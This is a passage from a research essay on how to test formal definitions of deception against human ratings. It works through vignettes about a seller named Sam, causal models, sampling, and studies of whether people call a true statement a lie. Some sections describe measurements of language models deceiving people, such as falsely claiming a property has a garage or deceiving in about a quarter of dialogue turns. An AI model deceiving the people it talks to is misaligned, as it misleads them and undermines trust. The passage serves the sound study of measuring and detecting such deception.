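The same problem affects any definition of deception that requires the speaker to cause the false belief. Suppose Sam's colleague Ana emails Luca about the non-existent garage and convinces him. An hour later, Sam tells him the same thing. In a model with one variable for each message and one for Luca's belief, both messages count as causes, so Sam may count as deceiving Luca. If the model also has variables for which message convinced Luca, only Ana's message counts as a cause, so Sam has at most tried to deceive him.

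The values a variable can take matter too. Suppose the house has a carport, which is a roof on posts with no walls. Sam again says it has a garage, and Luca's belief again rises from 0.5 to 0.95. If the variable is "the house has a garage", the truth is 0 and misalignment is +0.45. If the variable is "the house has somewhere covered to park", Luca may take Sam's claim as evidence for that and his belief may rise by the same amount, but the truth is 1, so misalignment is −0.45. Suppose a rater thinks Luca only wanted to keep his car dry and answers that Sam didn't deceive him. That answer agrees with the definition in the second model, but a researcher who used the first model would record a disagreement.

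Halpern and Hitchcock think that the choice of variables in a model is partly subjective but that people can still give reasons for it. They suggest, among other things, adding variables to see whether the verdict settles. If it does, that is a good reason to accept the model at which it settled. To test a definition of deception, the researcher should write down the model before the story, then work out the verdict under a few other models that a sensible reader might have in mind. If the verdicts differ, the story needs rewriting.

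### Facts the story leaves out

Even with one agreed model, we can't interpret a disagreement between raters and a definition if the raters didn't have the facts that the definition uses. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) make this argument about studies of decision-making in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*. They say researchers can attribute people's poor decisions to bias only if the experiment gave participants the information that a perfectly rational agent would need to find the best decision. Otherwise participants guess what the problem is in different ways, and nobody can compare their answers. Of 39 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to find such shortcomings, only 10 met this requirement in at least one condition.

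There may be no best answer to whether Sam deceived Luca, so the requirement needs adapting. A researcher can ask whether someone who read only the vignette and applied the definition correctly would reach the verdict the researcher assigned. The finished pair passes this test for belief misalignment because a reader can see that Luca's belief moved away from the truth.

For the structural causal game definition, which Ward, Toni and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, also present, the version with the faulty floor plan does not pass. Under its behavioural reading of belief, Sam believes in the garage only if he would have acted differently had he known that there was none. The vignette doesn't include that fact:

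- If Sam would have told Luca the truth, he believes in the garage and has not deceived him.
- If Sam would have claimed a garage anyway, he doesn't count as believing in it. He then meets every condition for deceiving Luca, although he was sure that his statement was true.

A rater who answers "no" might be assuming that Sam would have told the truth had he known it, so the answer can't count against the definition. Adding the sentence "Had he known that there was no garage, he would have said so" determines whether the definition counts his claim as deception. But the sentence also makes Sam sound more honest, and it can't be true in the version where he knows there is no garage and claims one anyway, so the two versions no longer differ in only one variable. To test this definition, a researcher should write another pair in which Sam is sincerely mistaken in both versions and the only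 difference is what he would have said had he known the truth. This pair would also be a hard test, because the definition counts only one version as deception, while many raters might see no deception in either.

### Two checks on the finished story

To check that the vignette conveys the game, the researcher gives it to people who have never seen the game and asks them to fill in the variables. They say whether the house had a garage, what Sam thought before he spoke, how likely Luca thought a garage was before and after Sam spoke, what Sam wanted, and whether Luca would have visited if Sam had said nothing. These readers don't judge whether anyone deceived anyone. If several of them get the same variable wrong, the sentence that conveys it needs rewriting.

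Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations*, did something similar on a large scale. Each of their stories described a patient with post-traumatic stress disorder and was based on a diagram. The diagram had up to five components, such as memories of the trauma and a sense of current threat, and arrows showing which components influence others. A language model wrote the story. Another language model, which saw only the text, judged for each of the 20 possible arrows whether the story conveyed that influence.

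They compared the answers with the original diagrams using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of yes-or-no answers match perfectly and about 0 when they match no better than chance. The coefficient was 0.41 for stories written from the diagram, 0.03 for stories written from the same patient details without the diagram, and 0.01 for stories written from basic demographic facts alone. So the diagrams shaped the stories, but the match was far from perfect. The judge found 75% of the arrows in the diagram, but also reported 35% of the possible arrows that were not in it.

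That 35% suggests that readers of stories about deception may add facts as well as miss them. The form for the Sam and Luca story should include a few questions about things the story doesn't mention, such as whether Sam is short of money, with "the story doesn't say" as an option. The game has only a handful of variables, so a researcher can expect a much better result than 0.41. If fewer than nine in ten readers recover what Sam believed, for example, the matched pair can't provide the intended comparison.

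**Recomputing the definition.** The raters themselves can also report what they took the variables to be, after they have judged the story. The researcher then applies the definition to their answers instead of the intended values. Suppose that three raters judge the version with the faulty floor plan, where the intended misalignment is +0.45:

| Rater | Luca's belief before | Luca's belief after | Recomputed misalignment | Did Sam deceive Luca? |
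|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.95 | +0.45 | Yes |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | No |
| C | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.40 | No |

With the intended values, the definition matches only rater A's answer. With the raters' own values, it also matches B's, because B didn't think Luca trusted Sam. Only C's answer is evidence against the definition. Using the raters' own values is different from an attention check, since B may have read every word and still found Luca's trust unbelievable.

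The check could help explain the weak result for the nutrition scenario in the 2024 study. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the scenario was ambiguous about how the listener interprets the speaker. If they had asked raters how much the patient trusted the nutritionist, they could have recomputed regret from the answers and seen whether it matched human judgement more closely.

Raters may adjust their reports to fit the judgement they have just made. Someone who has answered "no" may decide afterwards that Luca can't have believed Sam. The readers who only reconstructed the game had no judgement to defend, so their answers offer a comparison. If nearly all of these readers say that Luca trusted Sam, but the raters who answered "no" say that he didn't, the recomputed agreement is probably too high. In any case, the researcher should report the agreement calculated with the intended values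 alongside the recomputed figure.

### Stories written by language models

Both Abdulhai papers used language models to produce the text. In the 2024 study, the formal model determined what the speaker would do and a language model put it into ordinary English. In the 2025 study, two language models talked to each other and another estimated the listener's beliefs from the conversation. The 2024 method stays closer to the formal game because the researchers know the variables before the text is written. With free conversation, they have to estimate some of them from the text, and any error in those estimates becomes an error in the definition's score.

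*The Point of No Return* (2026) also fixes the facts first. It has five settings in which language models can gain by deceiving, including a car sale and a job offer negotiation. The program specifies the full state of each setting, so it can label the result mechanically. These labels can't replace human ratings, but researchers could use the same approach to produce stories whose variables are known exactly.

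The main advantage of using a language model is that it can produce many vignettes. Oren and colleagues produced 16,500, too many to write by hand. A researcher testing a definition needs far fewer, but could still use twenty wordings of the Sam and Luca pair so that the result doesn't depend on one phrase. The model could also rewrite the same game to be about a used car or a holiday flat.

Fluent text can hide a missing or altered variable. The stories written without the diagram had been through the same checking and correction, but a reader still couldn't recover the diagram from them. A model asked to rewrite Sam's story with a different belief may also make him more hesitant or add that he "assures" Luca, so that the two versions differ in more than the belief.

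A story can also conflict with what readers know about the world. In a dialogue that Abdulhai and colleagues discuss, a nutritionist warns that cutting out all carbohydrates can reduce energy in the short term and suggests a balanced diet. They call the nutritionist moderately deceptive because, in the task's invented world, cutting out carbohydrates boosts energy. A rater who doesn't know or accept this rule may think the nutritionist gave good advice. That rater disagrees about diet but may still accept the definition of deception.

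Most of these risks shrink if the model has less freedom. The researcher can write the sentences that carry the variables and let the model vary only the setting around them. A word-by-word comparison of the two halves of each pair will then reveal any unplanned change. Putting back a missing sentence is better than asking for a new story, which might introduce new differences. Oren and colleagues made repairs this way, inserting a sentence for each missing link and leaving the rest alone. Even so, one of their eleven models typically left four links missing after all its attempts. People therefore still need to read a sample of the stories and reconstruct the game from them before any rater sees the stories.

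## Choosing which cases to test

Sam's successful lie counts as deception under every definition described so far, and most raters will probably agree. A test made up mostly of easy cases like this does little to distinguish between the definitions.

Most of the raters' time should go to cases where the definitions disagree. If two definitions differ on only 5 out of 100 cases, their agreement with the raters can differ by at most 5 percentage points, and one of them could be wrong in all five and still agree with the raters in 95% of cases. A few easy cases are also worth including, because if raters deny that a successful lie deceives anyone, either the vignette has failed or all the definitions are wrong.

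### Six variants of the Sam and Luca game

In each of these variants, Sam wants Luca to visit, and Luca initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to there being a garage. Unless stated otherwise, Luca trusts Sam, and a visit is worth +4 to Luca if there is a garage and −6 if there isn't.

- **Believed lie.** Sam knows that there is no garage and claims one. Luca's belief rises to 0.95, and he visits.
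- **Honest mistake.** There is no garage, but Sam's floor plan wrongly shows one, so he claims one. Had he known the truth, he would have told Luca.
- **Disbelieved lie.** Sam knows that there is no garage and claims one. Luca distrusts sellers, so his belief stays at 0.5 and he stays at home.
- **Misleading truth.** Sam knows that there is no garage. When Luca asks about one, Sam truthfully replies that the last owner kept two cars there, without adding that they stood in the drive. Luca's belief rises to 0.8, and he visits.
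- **Accidental truth.** Sam's floor plan wrongly shows no garage. He claims one to get a visit, and there is one.
- **Lucky falsehood.** Sam knows that there is no garage and claims one. Luca visits and finds a workshop that neither of them knew about. He likes it so much that the visit is worth +4 to him.

The table gives the result under three definitions. The intention-based definition is the one by Ward and colleagues, applied to the proposition that the house has a garage. For the other two, a result above zero counts as deception.

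| Case | Intention-based definition | Belief misalignment | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed lie | Deceives | +0.45 | +6 |
| Honest mistake | Does not deceive | +0.45 | +6 |
| Disbelieved lie | Does not deceive | 0 | 0 |
| Misleading truth | Deceives | +0.30 | +6 |
| Accidental truth | Does not deceive | −0.45 | −4 |
| Lucky falsehood | Deceives | +0.45 | −4 |

These three definitions disagree only on the honest mistake and the lucky falsehood. If raters say that Sam deceived Luca with the lucky falsehood but not with the honest mistake, the intention-based definition matches their judgements in all six cases, belief misalignment in five and regret in four. If they say that he deceived Luca in both, belief misalignment matches best. The regret column uses Luca's practical payoff as the reward. If the researcher used the accuracy of Luca's beliefs instead, the lucky falsehood would count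 as deception under regret too.

The other four cases test what the three definitions have in common. Raters who think a disbelieved lie deceives Luca disagree with all three. The misleading truth distinguishes the three definitions from a simpler rule that counts false statements, which Abdulhai and colleagues included for comparison in their 2025 paper. The accidental truth has the same structure as the version of Kneer's hotel story in which the manager had gone out. Few of Kneer's raters said that the human receptionist in that version actually deceived the guest.

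Two of the verdicts depend on how the researcher models the case. In the 2025 paper's notation, a speaker affirms, denies or omits each fact. Sam's remark about the two cars omits the garage, so the naive listener's belief would stay at 0.5 and the misalignment would be zero. In practice, though, a language model estimates the listener's beliefs, and its estimate could reflect the hint. The verdict on the accidental truth changes if the researcher includes a variable for what the floor plan shows. Luca then acts as though the plan showed a garage, which it doesn't, so under the intention-based definition Sam deceives him about the plan, though not about the garage.

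### Searching for cases that separate definitions

You can find a separating case by hand by changing a variable that one definition uses and another ignores, while keeping the rest fixed. Belief misalignment ignores both Sam's belief, which the intention-based definition uses, and Luca's payoff, which regret uses. Changing Sam's belief turns the believed lie into the honest mistake, and changing Luca's payoff produces the lucky falsehood.

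A program can search for cases more thoroughly. For *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) wrote one that checks every clause of the intention-based definition in every setting of a small game. If a second definition were added, the program could list every setting where the two give different results.

With one feature, the Sam and Luca game has 12 combinations of whether there is a garage, whether Sam thinks there is one, and whether he claims it, denies it or says nothing. If Luca trusts Sam and Sam wants a visit, the intention-based definition and belief misalignment disagree in three of them:

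- Sam sincerely but wrongly claims a garage.
- Sam sincerely but wrongly denies that there is one.
- Sam knows that there is a garage and denies it.

Few people would think of the last case. Luca's belief falls to 0.05 although there is a garage, so the misalignment is +0.45. But Sam gains nothing when Luca stays at home, so he did not intend that decision. The case is hard to turn into a story because readers will wonder why Sam lied against his own interest. If they decide he was saving the house for a friend, the intention clause holds and the two definitions agree.

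### The stone soup argument

Both kinds of search cover only variables already in the model. In 2010, Clark Glymour, David Danks and colleagues made a broader objection to how philosophers define actual causation, the relation between a particular event and what brought it about. They called their paper a "stone soup essay", after the folk tale in which a traveller boils a stone in water and villagers add vegetables until it becomes a meal.

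Philosophers usually compare a definition of causation with their intuitions about a stock of short examples, such as Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle. *Introduction to Special Issue on 'Actual Causation'* (Baumgartner and Glynn, 2013) summarises the objection that this method is bound to fail for two reasons. First, the stock examples are very simple and make up a tiny proportion of the possible causal structures, which are too numerous for intuition to survey. Second, many new causal features appear only in structures more complex than the stock examples.

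Even small structures can go unnoticed. In their review of Joseph Halpern's book *Actual Causality*, Rosenberg and Glymour describe a structure with only three variables that nobody seems to have discussed before. One event brings about a second, and either is enough for the outcome. They argue that Halpern's definition gives an unacceptable result in one story with this structure.

The number of possible deception games grows just as quickly. Suppose a house has several features, each present or absent, and Sam claims, denies or omits each one. That makes 2 × 3 = 6 possibilities per feature. Sam may also think the feature is present or absent, and Luca may initially think its presence is unlikely, as likely as not, or likely.

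| Variables | 1 feature | 2 features | 5 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth and message | 6 | 36 | 7,776 |
| Also Sam's belief | 12 | 144 | 248,832 |
| Also Luca's starting belief | 36 | 1,296 | 60,466,176 |

The house task in the 2025 paper by Abdulhai and colleagues has five features, and people rated 15 dialogues from it. If each dialogue contained one message and no two dialogues repeated the same combination of truth and message, they would cover about 0.2% of the 7,776 combinations.

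These counts overstate the problem somewhat, because many of the cases are alike. If a lie about the garage is equivalent to a lie about the garden, only the number of features of each kind matters, and the 7,776 cases reduce to 252. But the features have to be interchangeable for raters as well as for the definition. They aren't interchangeable under regret if Luca needs a garage and doesn't care about the garden.

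Suppose that Sam lies to his colleague Ana, who believes him and repeats the claim to Luca. If the researcher scores Ana's conversation with Luca, her misalignment is +0.45, but Sam has no conversation with Luca to score. Most people would probably say that Sam deceived Luca through Ana. A researcher who tested only cases with one speaker would not discover that the definition needs a rule for messages that pass through someone else.

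### Sampling the space or claiming less

One reply to the first part of the argument is that a researcher doesn't have to survey the whole space. If a definition is wrong in a share q of cases, the chance that n cases drawn at random reveal no error is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If a definition is wrong in a fraction q of the space, the chance that it matches the majority of raters in all n randomly drawn cases is (1 − q)^n, which falls to about 5% when q is 3/n. So if the definition matches in all 300 randomly drawn cases, the researcher can be fairly confident that it is wrong in no more than about 1% of the space. The size of the space hardly matters, just as an opinion poll doesn't need more people in a larger country.

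But 1% of 7,776 is still 78 cases, and they could be the ones that people care about most. Random sampling also produces many dull cases, such as Sam saying nothing about a feature that Luca doesn't want. It is better to group the cases by which definitions count them as deception, then draw at random from each group. The researcher can report the result for each group, or weight the results by group size to estimate agreement over all the cases.

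No sample of two-person games includes Ana, though. The researcher can deal with that by making a narrower claim, for example that the definition matches ordinary judgement when one speaker makes one statement about one fact to one listener who trusts him. With Luca's prior and the payoffs fixed, that claim covers 8 combinations, or 12 if silence counts as a message, so raters can judge them all. It doesn't cover gossip, advertising or long negotiations, which further studies would have to test.

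Baumgartner and Glynn also summarise other replies to the stone soup argument. Ned Hall and L. A. Paul defend trying to reduce causation to something more basic and propose rules for doing it well. Danks instead studies what people use the concept of causation for and which mental processes produce their judgements about it. Glymour and his co-authors themselves recommended stating general principles and justifying them by how well they support inference and control, even if this means slightly revising the everyday concept.

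A researcher testing a definition of deception can adapt Danks's approach by measuring how much each variable changes the ratings, as well as counting matches. If correcting Sam's false belief raises the share of "yes" answers by about the same amount for houses, cars and holiday flats, the researcher has some reason to expect a similar effect in untested cases, and more reason than a list of correct verdicts would give. All these replies assume that judgements about cases are evidence, which is a separate dispute.

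### Constructed vignettes and sampled dialogues

A researcher can construct cases or sample them from real or simulated conversations. Constructed vignettes are useful mainly because the researcher knows every variable and can make a separating case on purpose. Sampled dialogues show how the definition performs on the material it is meant for, including vague answers and changes of subject that a researcher might not think to write.

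Sampled dialogues may contain few cases on which definitions disagree. In 2025, Abdulhai and colleagues tested measures of deception on 60 sampled dialogues. Belief misalignment had the highest correlation with human ratings, at 0.79, followed closely by their "deceptive regret", at 0.74, which ignores whether beliefs move towards or away from the truth. The two measures would give very different results if an honest speaker corrected a badly mistaken listener. A set with many such conversations would have been a harder test of whether the direction of belief change matters to raters.

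The speaker's belief is often unknown in a sampled dialogue, especially if the speaker is a language model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that language models' beliefs are less stable than those of humans or animals and depend much more on context. Without knowing what the speaker believed, a researcher can't tell a lie from an honest mistake.

Human writers can report whether they believe what they write. In an example from Velutharambath and colleagues, two people give the same argument that the Earth is flat, but only one of them believes it. Such texts, together with the writers' reported beliefs, would give raters something close to a matched pair in natural language.

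With a language model, the researcher can change part of the conversation and rerun it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) uses this approach to test rival explanations of deceptive behaviour. It reproduces the structure of earlier experiments and adds interventions to find out, for instance, whether misleading the recipient contributed to the model's preference for an answer. A researcher could take a sampled sales conversation in which the model falsely claims that a property has a garage, and rerun it after removing the model's incentive to secure a visit. If the false claim disappears, the model probably made it to get the visit. If the claim remains, it is more likely to have been a mistake.

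A sensible order is to use constructed vignettes to choose between definitions, then sampled dialogues to check whether the chosen definition also works on ordinary conversation.

### The share of deceptive cases

If a researcher samples interactions as they occur, few of them may involve deception. In the war game by Ward and colleagues, which Sahbane and colleagues reuse, the signaller deceives the target one time in ten. A rule that never finds deception would be useless, but it would be right in 90% of plays.

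Suppose that a better definition agrees with raters on 95% of the cases they consider honest and 60% of the cases they consider deceptive. Its overall agreement depends heavily on the mix:

| Share of deceptive cases | The definition | A rule that never finds deception |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.5% | 90% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 50% |

The definition is equally good in both rows, so the researcher should report agreement on deceptive and honest cases separately. A balanced set is better for comparing definitions because it includes enough deceptive cases to measure agreement on them. To estimate how the definition would perform in use, the researcher can weight the two figures by how common deceptive and honest cases are in that setting.

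That share depends on how deception is measured. Abdulhai and colleagues report that language models behave deceptively in about 26% of dialogue turns when not instructed to deceive, but another measure could give a different figure. It is therefore better to balance the set on variables such as whether the statement is true and whether Sam believes it than on the verdicts of the definition under test.

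The honest cases should also be difficult. If they consist only of Sam accurately listing the bedrooms, almost any rule can distinguish them from lies. Better cases can be drawn from the rules for annotators in *AgentDecept*, under which an agent does not deceive the user by being honestly uncertain, openly refusing a task or admitting that its work is incomplete. For example, Sam could say "I think there's a garage, but I haven't checked", and Luca could visit and find none. Belief misalignment would still be positive if Sam's statement made Luca even slightly more confident that there was a garage, but many raters might think Sam had been fair to him.

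Raters may also judge a case against the others they have just seen. After ten blatant lies, the remark about the two cars might seem almost innocent. To check for this, the researcher can show the same few vignettes to two groups, one that otherwise reads mostly lies and one that otherwise reads mostly honest conversations.

### Several stories for each case

A single story can make a definition look better or worse than it is. Rosenberg and Glymour show this with their three-variable structure. In one story, a machine part is stuck in the on position and switches on a second part. Either part alone is enough to produce the faulty output. Under Halpern's definition, only the stuck part is a cause, which is the right answer for an engineer who wants to fix the machine.

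In the other story, a gang leader orders his obedient followers to join him in a murder, and they all shoot at once. Any one shot would have killed the victim. Under the same definition, the leader is the only cause of the death, which the reviewers call "a morally intolerable result". The reviewers relied on their own judgement and collected no ratings, but their example shows how the definition could pass a test that used only the machine story and fail one that used only the gang story.

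The same could happen with deception. A poker player who bets heavily on a weak hand makes an opponent believe something false, act on it and lose money. This case could have the same formal values as the one in which Sam's lie is believed, yet some raters may refuse to call it deceiving because bluffing is part of the game. The subject of a lie may matter too. *Does It Matter What People Lie About?* (Jung, Krebs and Leszczyńska) studied judgements of lies in contract negotiations and used a range of common lies for this reason. Participants were generally more willing to call a lie immoral than to let the deceived person cancel the contract.

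More raters can't make up for having only one story. Suppose that the share of "yes" answers to the same formal case varies from story to story with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and that about half of all raters answer "yes". If N raters each judge one vignette, spread evenly over K stories, the standard error of the average in percentage points is

√(15² / K + 50² / N)

| Stories | Raters | Standard error |
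|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 15.4 points |
| 1 | 2,000 | 15.0 points |
| 8 | 200 | 6.4 points |

Using ten times as many raters barely improves the estimate, while using eight stories cuts the error by more than half. The 15-point figure is an assumption, but a small pilot study could estimate the real value. The final analysis also has to treat the stories as a sample, for example by including random effects for stories.

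The stories should differ in plot as well as wording. For the honest mistake, Sam could sell a house with a wrong floor plan, a car with a wrong service record or a holiday flat with a wrong map. Every story should appear in both halves of the matched pair, so that differences between plots don't affect the comparison. The researcher should also report the result for each story, because an average of 65% could mean that 90% of raters said "yes" for the house and 40% for the poker game.

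### Cases the definition's authors have not seen

People who know the test cases can adjust a definition until it passes. Rosenberg and Glymour describe how Halpern added conditions about what is normal to his definition of causation, designing each new version to handle a counterexample to the one before. The first version explains that we don't usually say oxygen caused a forest fire because a world without oxygen is less normal than the actual one. But it also implies that a gardener who waters her plants as usual doesn't cause them to survive. And if it is abnormal for Billy to throw and miss, Suzy's throw no longer counts as the cause of the broken bottle, as it correctly did before the change.

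Rerunning all the old cases after every change would catch the problem with Suzy, but it wouldn't show whether the new version works on cases that played no part in its design. Testing that requires held-back cases, which the people writing the definition don't see until it is final.

The same problem arises with statistical fitting. Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) used regression to combine regret based on practical payoffs with regret based on beliefs. In the housing scenario, the two parts correlated with human ratings at 0.34 and 0.67, and the combination at 0.70. An ordinary linear regression chooses the weights that best fit the ratings, so on those same ratings the combination can't do worse than either part alone. With about 500 interactions per scenario and so few weights, chance probably explains little of the gain. But the researchers mention no held-back cases, so we don't know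 whether the same weights would work on other cases. They could have fitted the weights on the housing and small-talk scenarios and tested them on nutrition.

Someone other than the authors should write the held-out cases. This person gets the list of variables but not the definition, and can also invent cases the list doesn't cover, such as Ana passing on Sam's lie. Meanwhile, the authors finalise the definition, including any cut-off for a yes-or-no verdict and the rules for turning a story into a formal model. Without those rules, they could change a failed verdict by remodelling the story. They then submit verdicts on the new cases before anyone collects ratings.

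If researchers revise a definition after seeing its results on the held-back cases, they need new cases to test the revised version, because the old ones have influenced its design.

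## Wording the question and the answer options

Even with well-chosen cases, the wording of the question can decide which definition matches people's judgements. For example, there is a dispute over whether a lie has to be false. Most philosophers hold the subjective view, on which a speaker lies if he asserts something he believes to be false, even if it happens to be true. On the objective view, the statement must also be false. Each side claims that its view is the ordinary one, and each has given hundreds of people stories in which a speaker asserts something true that he believes to be false. The share of people who said that the speaker lied ranged from 5% to 82%, depending on the answer options.

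### Did Jacob lie?

In *The Truth about Lying* (2015), Turri and Turri told people about Jacob, whose friend Mary has exposed government corruption. Federal agents ask him where she is. Jacob thinks she is at her brother's house, so he says she is at the grocery store. But she really is at the grocery store, and the agents find her there.

In the first experiment, 170 people in the United States read one of two stories about a man named Jacob. In one, he tells some agents something he believes is false, but it turns out to be true. In the other, he tells them what he believes and is wrong. Some participants had to say whether Jacob lied, and others whether he told the truth. If "he didn't tell the truth" is counted as "he lied", 78% said he lied when his statement was dishonest but true, and 8% when it was honest but false.

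This fits the subjective view, but Turri and Turri suspected that yes and no were too few options. Someone who thinks that Jacob tried to lie and failed can't say so, and "no" makes him sound honest. That person might answer "yes" to acknowledge how things looked to Jacob, which they call perspective-taking, or to express disapproval. They therefore ran two more experiments with options that mention the attempt:

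- In Experiment 2, 167 people chose among four descriptions. Jacob tried to tell the truth and succeeded, tried to tell the truth but failed, tried to tell a lie and succeeded, or tried to tell a lie but failed. When his dishonest statement was true, 88% said he tried to tell a lie but failed. Only 2 of 41 said he succeeded.
- In Experiment 3, 80 people first marked Jacob's statement as objectively true or false. They then chose between saying that Jacob had tried to lie and succeeded, and saying that he had tried but "only thinks he lied". The share who said he actually lied was 90% when the statement was false and 10% when it was true.

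They concluded that lying requires falsity. Wiegmann, Samland and Waldmann replied in *Lying despite telling the truth* (2016) that the new answer options had changed the question. On the subjective view, lying only requires saying something you believe is false, so people who try to lie almost always succeed. "Tried to lie but failed" therefore makes little sense to someone who holds that view, and they may assume the researcher is asking whether Jacob managed to say something false.

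To block that reading, Wiegmann and colleagues repeated both experiments with answer options that mentioned that Jacob's statement turned out to be true. Participants could say that he lied "although what he said turned out to be true" or that he failed to lie because it turned out to be true. In one experiment 72% said that he lied, and in the other 81% did. They also tried the format on a story with an obvious answer, in which Jacob makes a promise, tries to keep it and fails. Most people chose "He tried to make a promise but failed to make a promise", although he had plainly made one.

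### Did Karen lie?

In *Lying, Fast and Slow* (2021), Turri and Turri defended the perspective-taking explanation. Their third experiment used a story about Karen, whose neighbour asks whether her children swam in his pool while he was away. She thinks they did but says they didn't. Some of the 169 participants read that the children had swum there, and the rest read that they hadn't. Half of the participants chose between "Karen lied" and "Karen didn't lie". The others chose between saying that Karen thinks she lied and did lie, and saying that she thinks she lied but didn't.

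When Karen's statement was false, 95% said that she lied with either pair of options. When it was true, 67% said so with the plain options and 26% with the contrasting ones. The story was the same, so the difference of 41 percentage points came from the options. Turri and Turri argue that the contrasting options removed perspective-taking. They also point out that a participant in an earlier experiment had already drawn the same contrast, writing of another speaker, "She believed she was lying, but she was in fact telling the truth."

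Three experiments from 2023 tested this explanation with the version of Karen's story in which her statement is true.

In the first experiment, 300 participants answered yes or no to whether Karen lied. Half first read an instruction to answer from their own perspective and to use every fact in the story. In both groups, 73% said she lied. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the instruction runs from about −9 to +11 percentage points, so the instruction can't account for a drop of 41 points. But an instruction might not stop people from taking Karen's perspective, and it doesn't address disapproval.

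In the second, 600 people answered either the yes-or-no question or the contrasting options. Some then classified their own answer as "Karen did lie" or "Karen did not lie", and others predicted how a researcher would classify it. The classification matched the first answer for 93% to 94% of people who got the yes-or-no question, but for only 48% to 52% of those who got the contrasting options. Of those who had chosen "thinks she lied but did not actually lie", 58% classified their answer as meaning that Karen did lie, or expected the researcher to.

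The third offered 150 people two options: Karen lied although her statement was factually true, or she didn't lie because it was factually true. Most of them (82%) chose the first.

The table collects the results for speakers who disbelieve what they say but happen to be right.

| Year | Speaker | What participants chose between | Share who said the speaker lied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Jacob | Yes or no | 78% |
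| 2015 | Jacob | Four options, including "tried to tell a lie but failed" | 5% |
| 2015 | Jacob | Actually lied, or only thinks he lied | 10% |
| 2016 | Jacob | The same, with a reminder that his statement was true | 81% |
| 2021 | Karen | Lied or didn't lie | 67% |
| 2021 | Karen | Thinks she lied and did, or thinks she lied but didn't | 26% |
| 2023 | Karen | Yes or no | 73% |
| 2023 | Karen | Lied although it was true, or didn't lie because it was true | 82% |

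### What each side can still claim

Supporters of the subjective view can point out that whenever people answer a plain question, most call a true statement a lie if the speaker believed it was false. They also have good evidence that many people who chose "did not actually lie" meant something else. The promise story is especially strong evidence against the contrasting options, because there they produced an answer that nobody could defend.

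The 2023 experiments don't settle the matter, though. The question that asked people to classify their answers had only two options, "did lie" and "did not lie", so perspective-taking or disapproval could have raised the share of "did lie" there too. Neither option in the third experiment mentioned trying to lie, so a participant who thought Karen had tried and failed still couldn't say so.

Responses to Jacob's honest mistake are some evidence that people do take the speaker's perspective. In the first experiment, only about 7 of the 87 people who read about the mistake said that he lied or didn't tell the truth, even though his statement was false. When given four options, 88% of those who read about it said he tried to tell the truth but failed. The yes-or-no answers seem to follow what Jacob believed, but they might also reflect a looser use of "tell the truth" to mean "speak sincerely".

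Defenders of the objective view can also argue that falsity affects the answers even when the options are plain. In another of the 2021 experiments, 125 people had to think for at least 30 seconds before answering yes or no. They judged the statement a lie in 94% of cases when it was false and 58% when it was true. Another 103 people described a dishonest statement in one word of their own, and 58% used "lie" or a related word when it was false, compared with 20% when it was true. The second result is weaker evidence because the story ended by saying whether the statement was true or false, which may have suggested those words.

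These differences would be hard to explain if falsity had no connection with the ordinary concept of lying. Turri and Turri now think the best-supported interpretation may be that lies are typically false but don't have to be, just as birds typically fly but penguins don't. They also allow that people may have more than one concept of lying. A definition that requires falsity does badly on the yes-or-no data, but a graded definition in which falsity made no difference would also do badly.

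### "Lie", "deceive" or "mislead"

A question that tests a definition of deceiving should use the word "deceive". Asking about lying as well can help, because people may use whichever word the question offers to express what they think of the speaker.

Viebahn and colleagues compared two question formats in the second experiment of their study of insincere questions. One group of 107 people said only whether the speaker in each story lied. Another 107 answered separate yes-or-no questions about whether the speaker lied, deceived and misled. They could answer "yes" to all three, rather than having to choose from a list that included "misled but did not lie".

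The extra questions made almost no difference to clear lies or to questions that presupposed something false. When a man asks "Did you know that John owns a Mercedes?", knowing that John doesn't, 90% called it a lie without the extra questions and 91% with them. But for some other stories the share fell:

- A therapist, like the doctor in Viebahn's example, truthfully tells a woman that her son was happy and healthy yesterday, knowing that he has since died. About half called this a lie without the extra questions, and 40% with them, a difference small enough to be chance.
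- A man packs his bags and leaves in a taxi so that his neighbour will think he is going on a journey. The share who said he lied fell from 46% to 30%.
- In another story about a misleading remark, the share fell from 69% to 45%.

Some people who were given only the word "lie" probably used it to say that the speaker deceived someone. Seeing three questions side by side may also have made people look for a difference between the words that they would otherwise have ignored.

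The same could happen with Sam's truthful remark about the two cars. If raters are asked only whether he deceived Luca, some may answer "no" because what he said was true, when they mean that he didn't lie. A second question about lying lets them say that separately. Viebahn and colleagues had no group that was asked only about deceiving, so their results don't show how much adding the second question would change answers about deceiving. A pilot study would have to measure this.

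### Yes or no, or a scale

Coleman and Kay used a graded measure of lying as early as 1981, a scale from 1 (not a lie) to 7 (a lie). In one of their stories, Katerina hasn't studied for a test, so she tells her mother that she is ill. Her mother takes her temperature, and Katerina finds to her surprise that she has measles. The average rating was 5.16.

As with Rosero and colleagues' robot stories, the average doesn't show how people's answers were divided. Of the 68 participants, 50 gave ratings on the "lie" side of the scale, 14 on the other side, and 4 couldn't say. Researchers should therefore always report the spread of ratings. Turri and Turri add that Coleman and Kay's participants knew the purpose of the study, and that the stories differed in more than whether the statement was true.

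A larger study of conversational implicatures shows the same problem. An implicature is something a speaker gets across without saying it, like Sam's suggestion that the house has a garage when he mentions the two cars. Wiegmann, Willemsen and Meibauer (2022), in *Lying, Deceptive Implicatures, and Commitment*, wrote fourteen stories with deceptive implicatures. In one, Robert tells his friends that he saw Ben, who is married, kissing a woman in a hotel bar, although he knows that the woman was Ben's wife. The analysis included 371 of the 402 people who started the survey. Of these, 185 judged the implicatures, and the others judged versions in which the speaker lied outright or told the whole truth.

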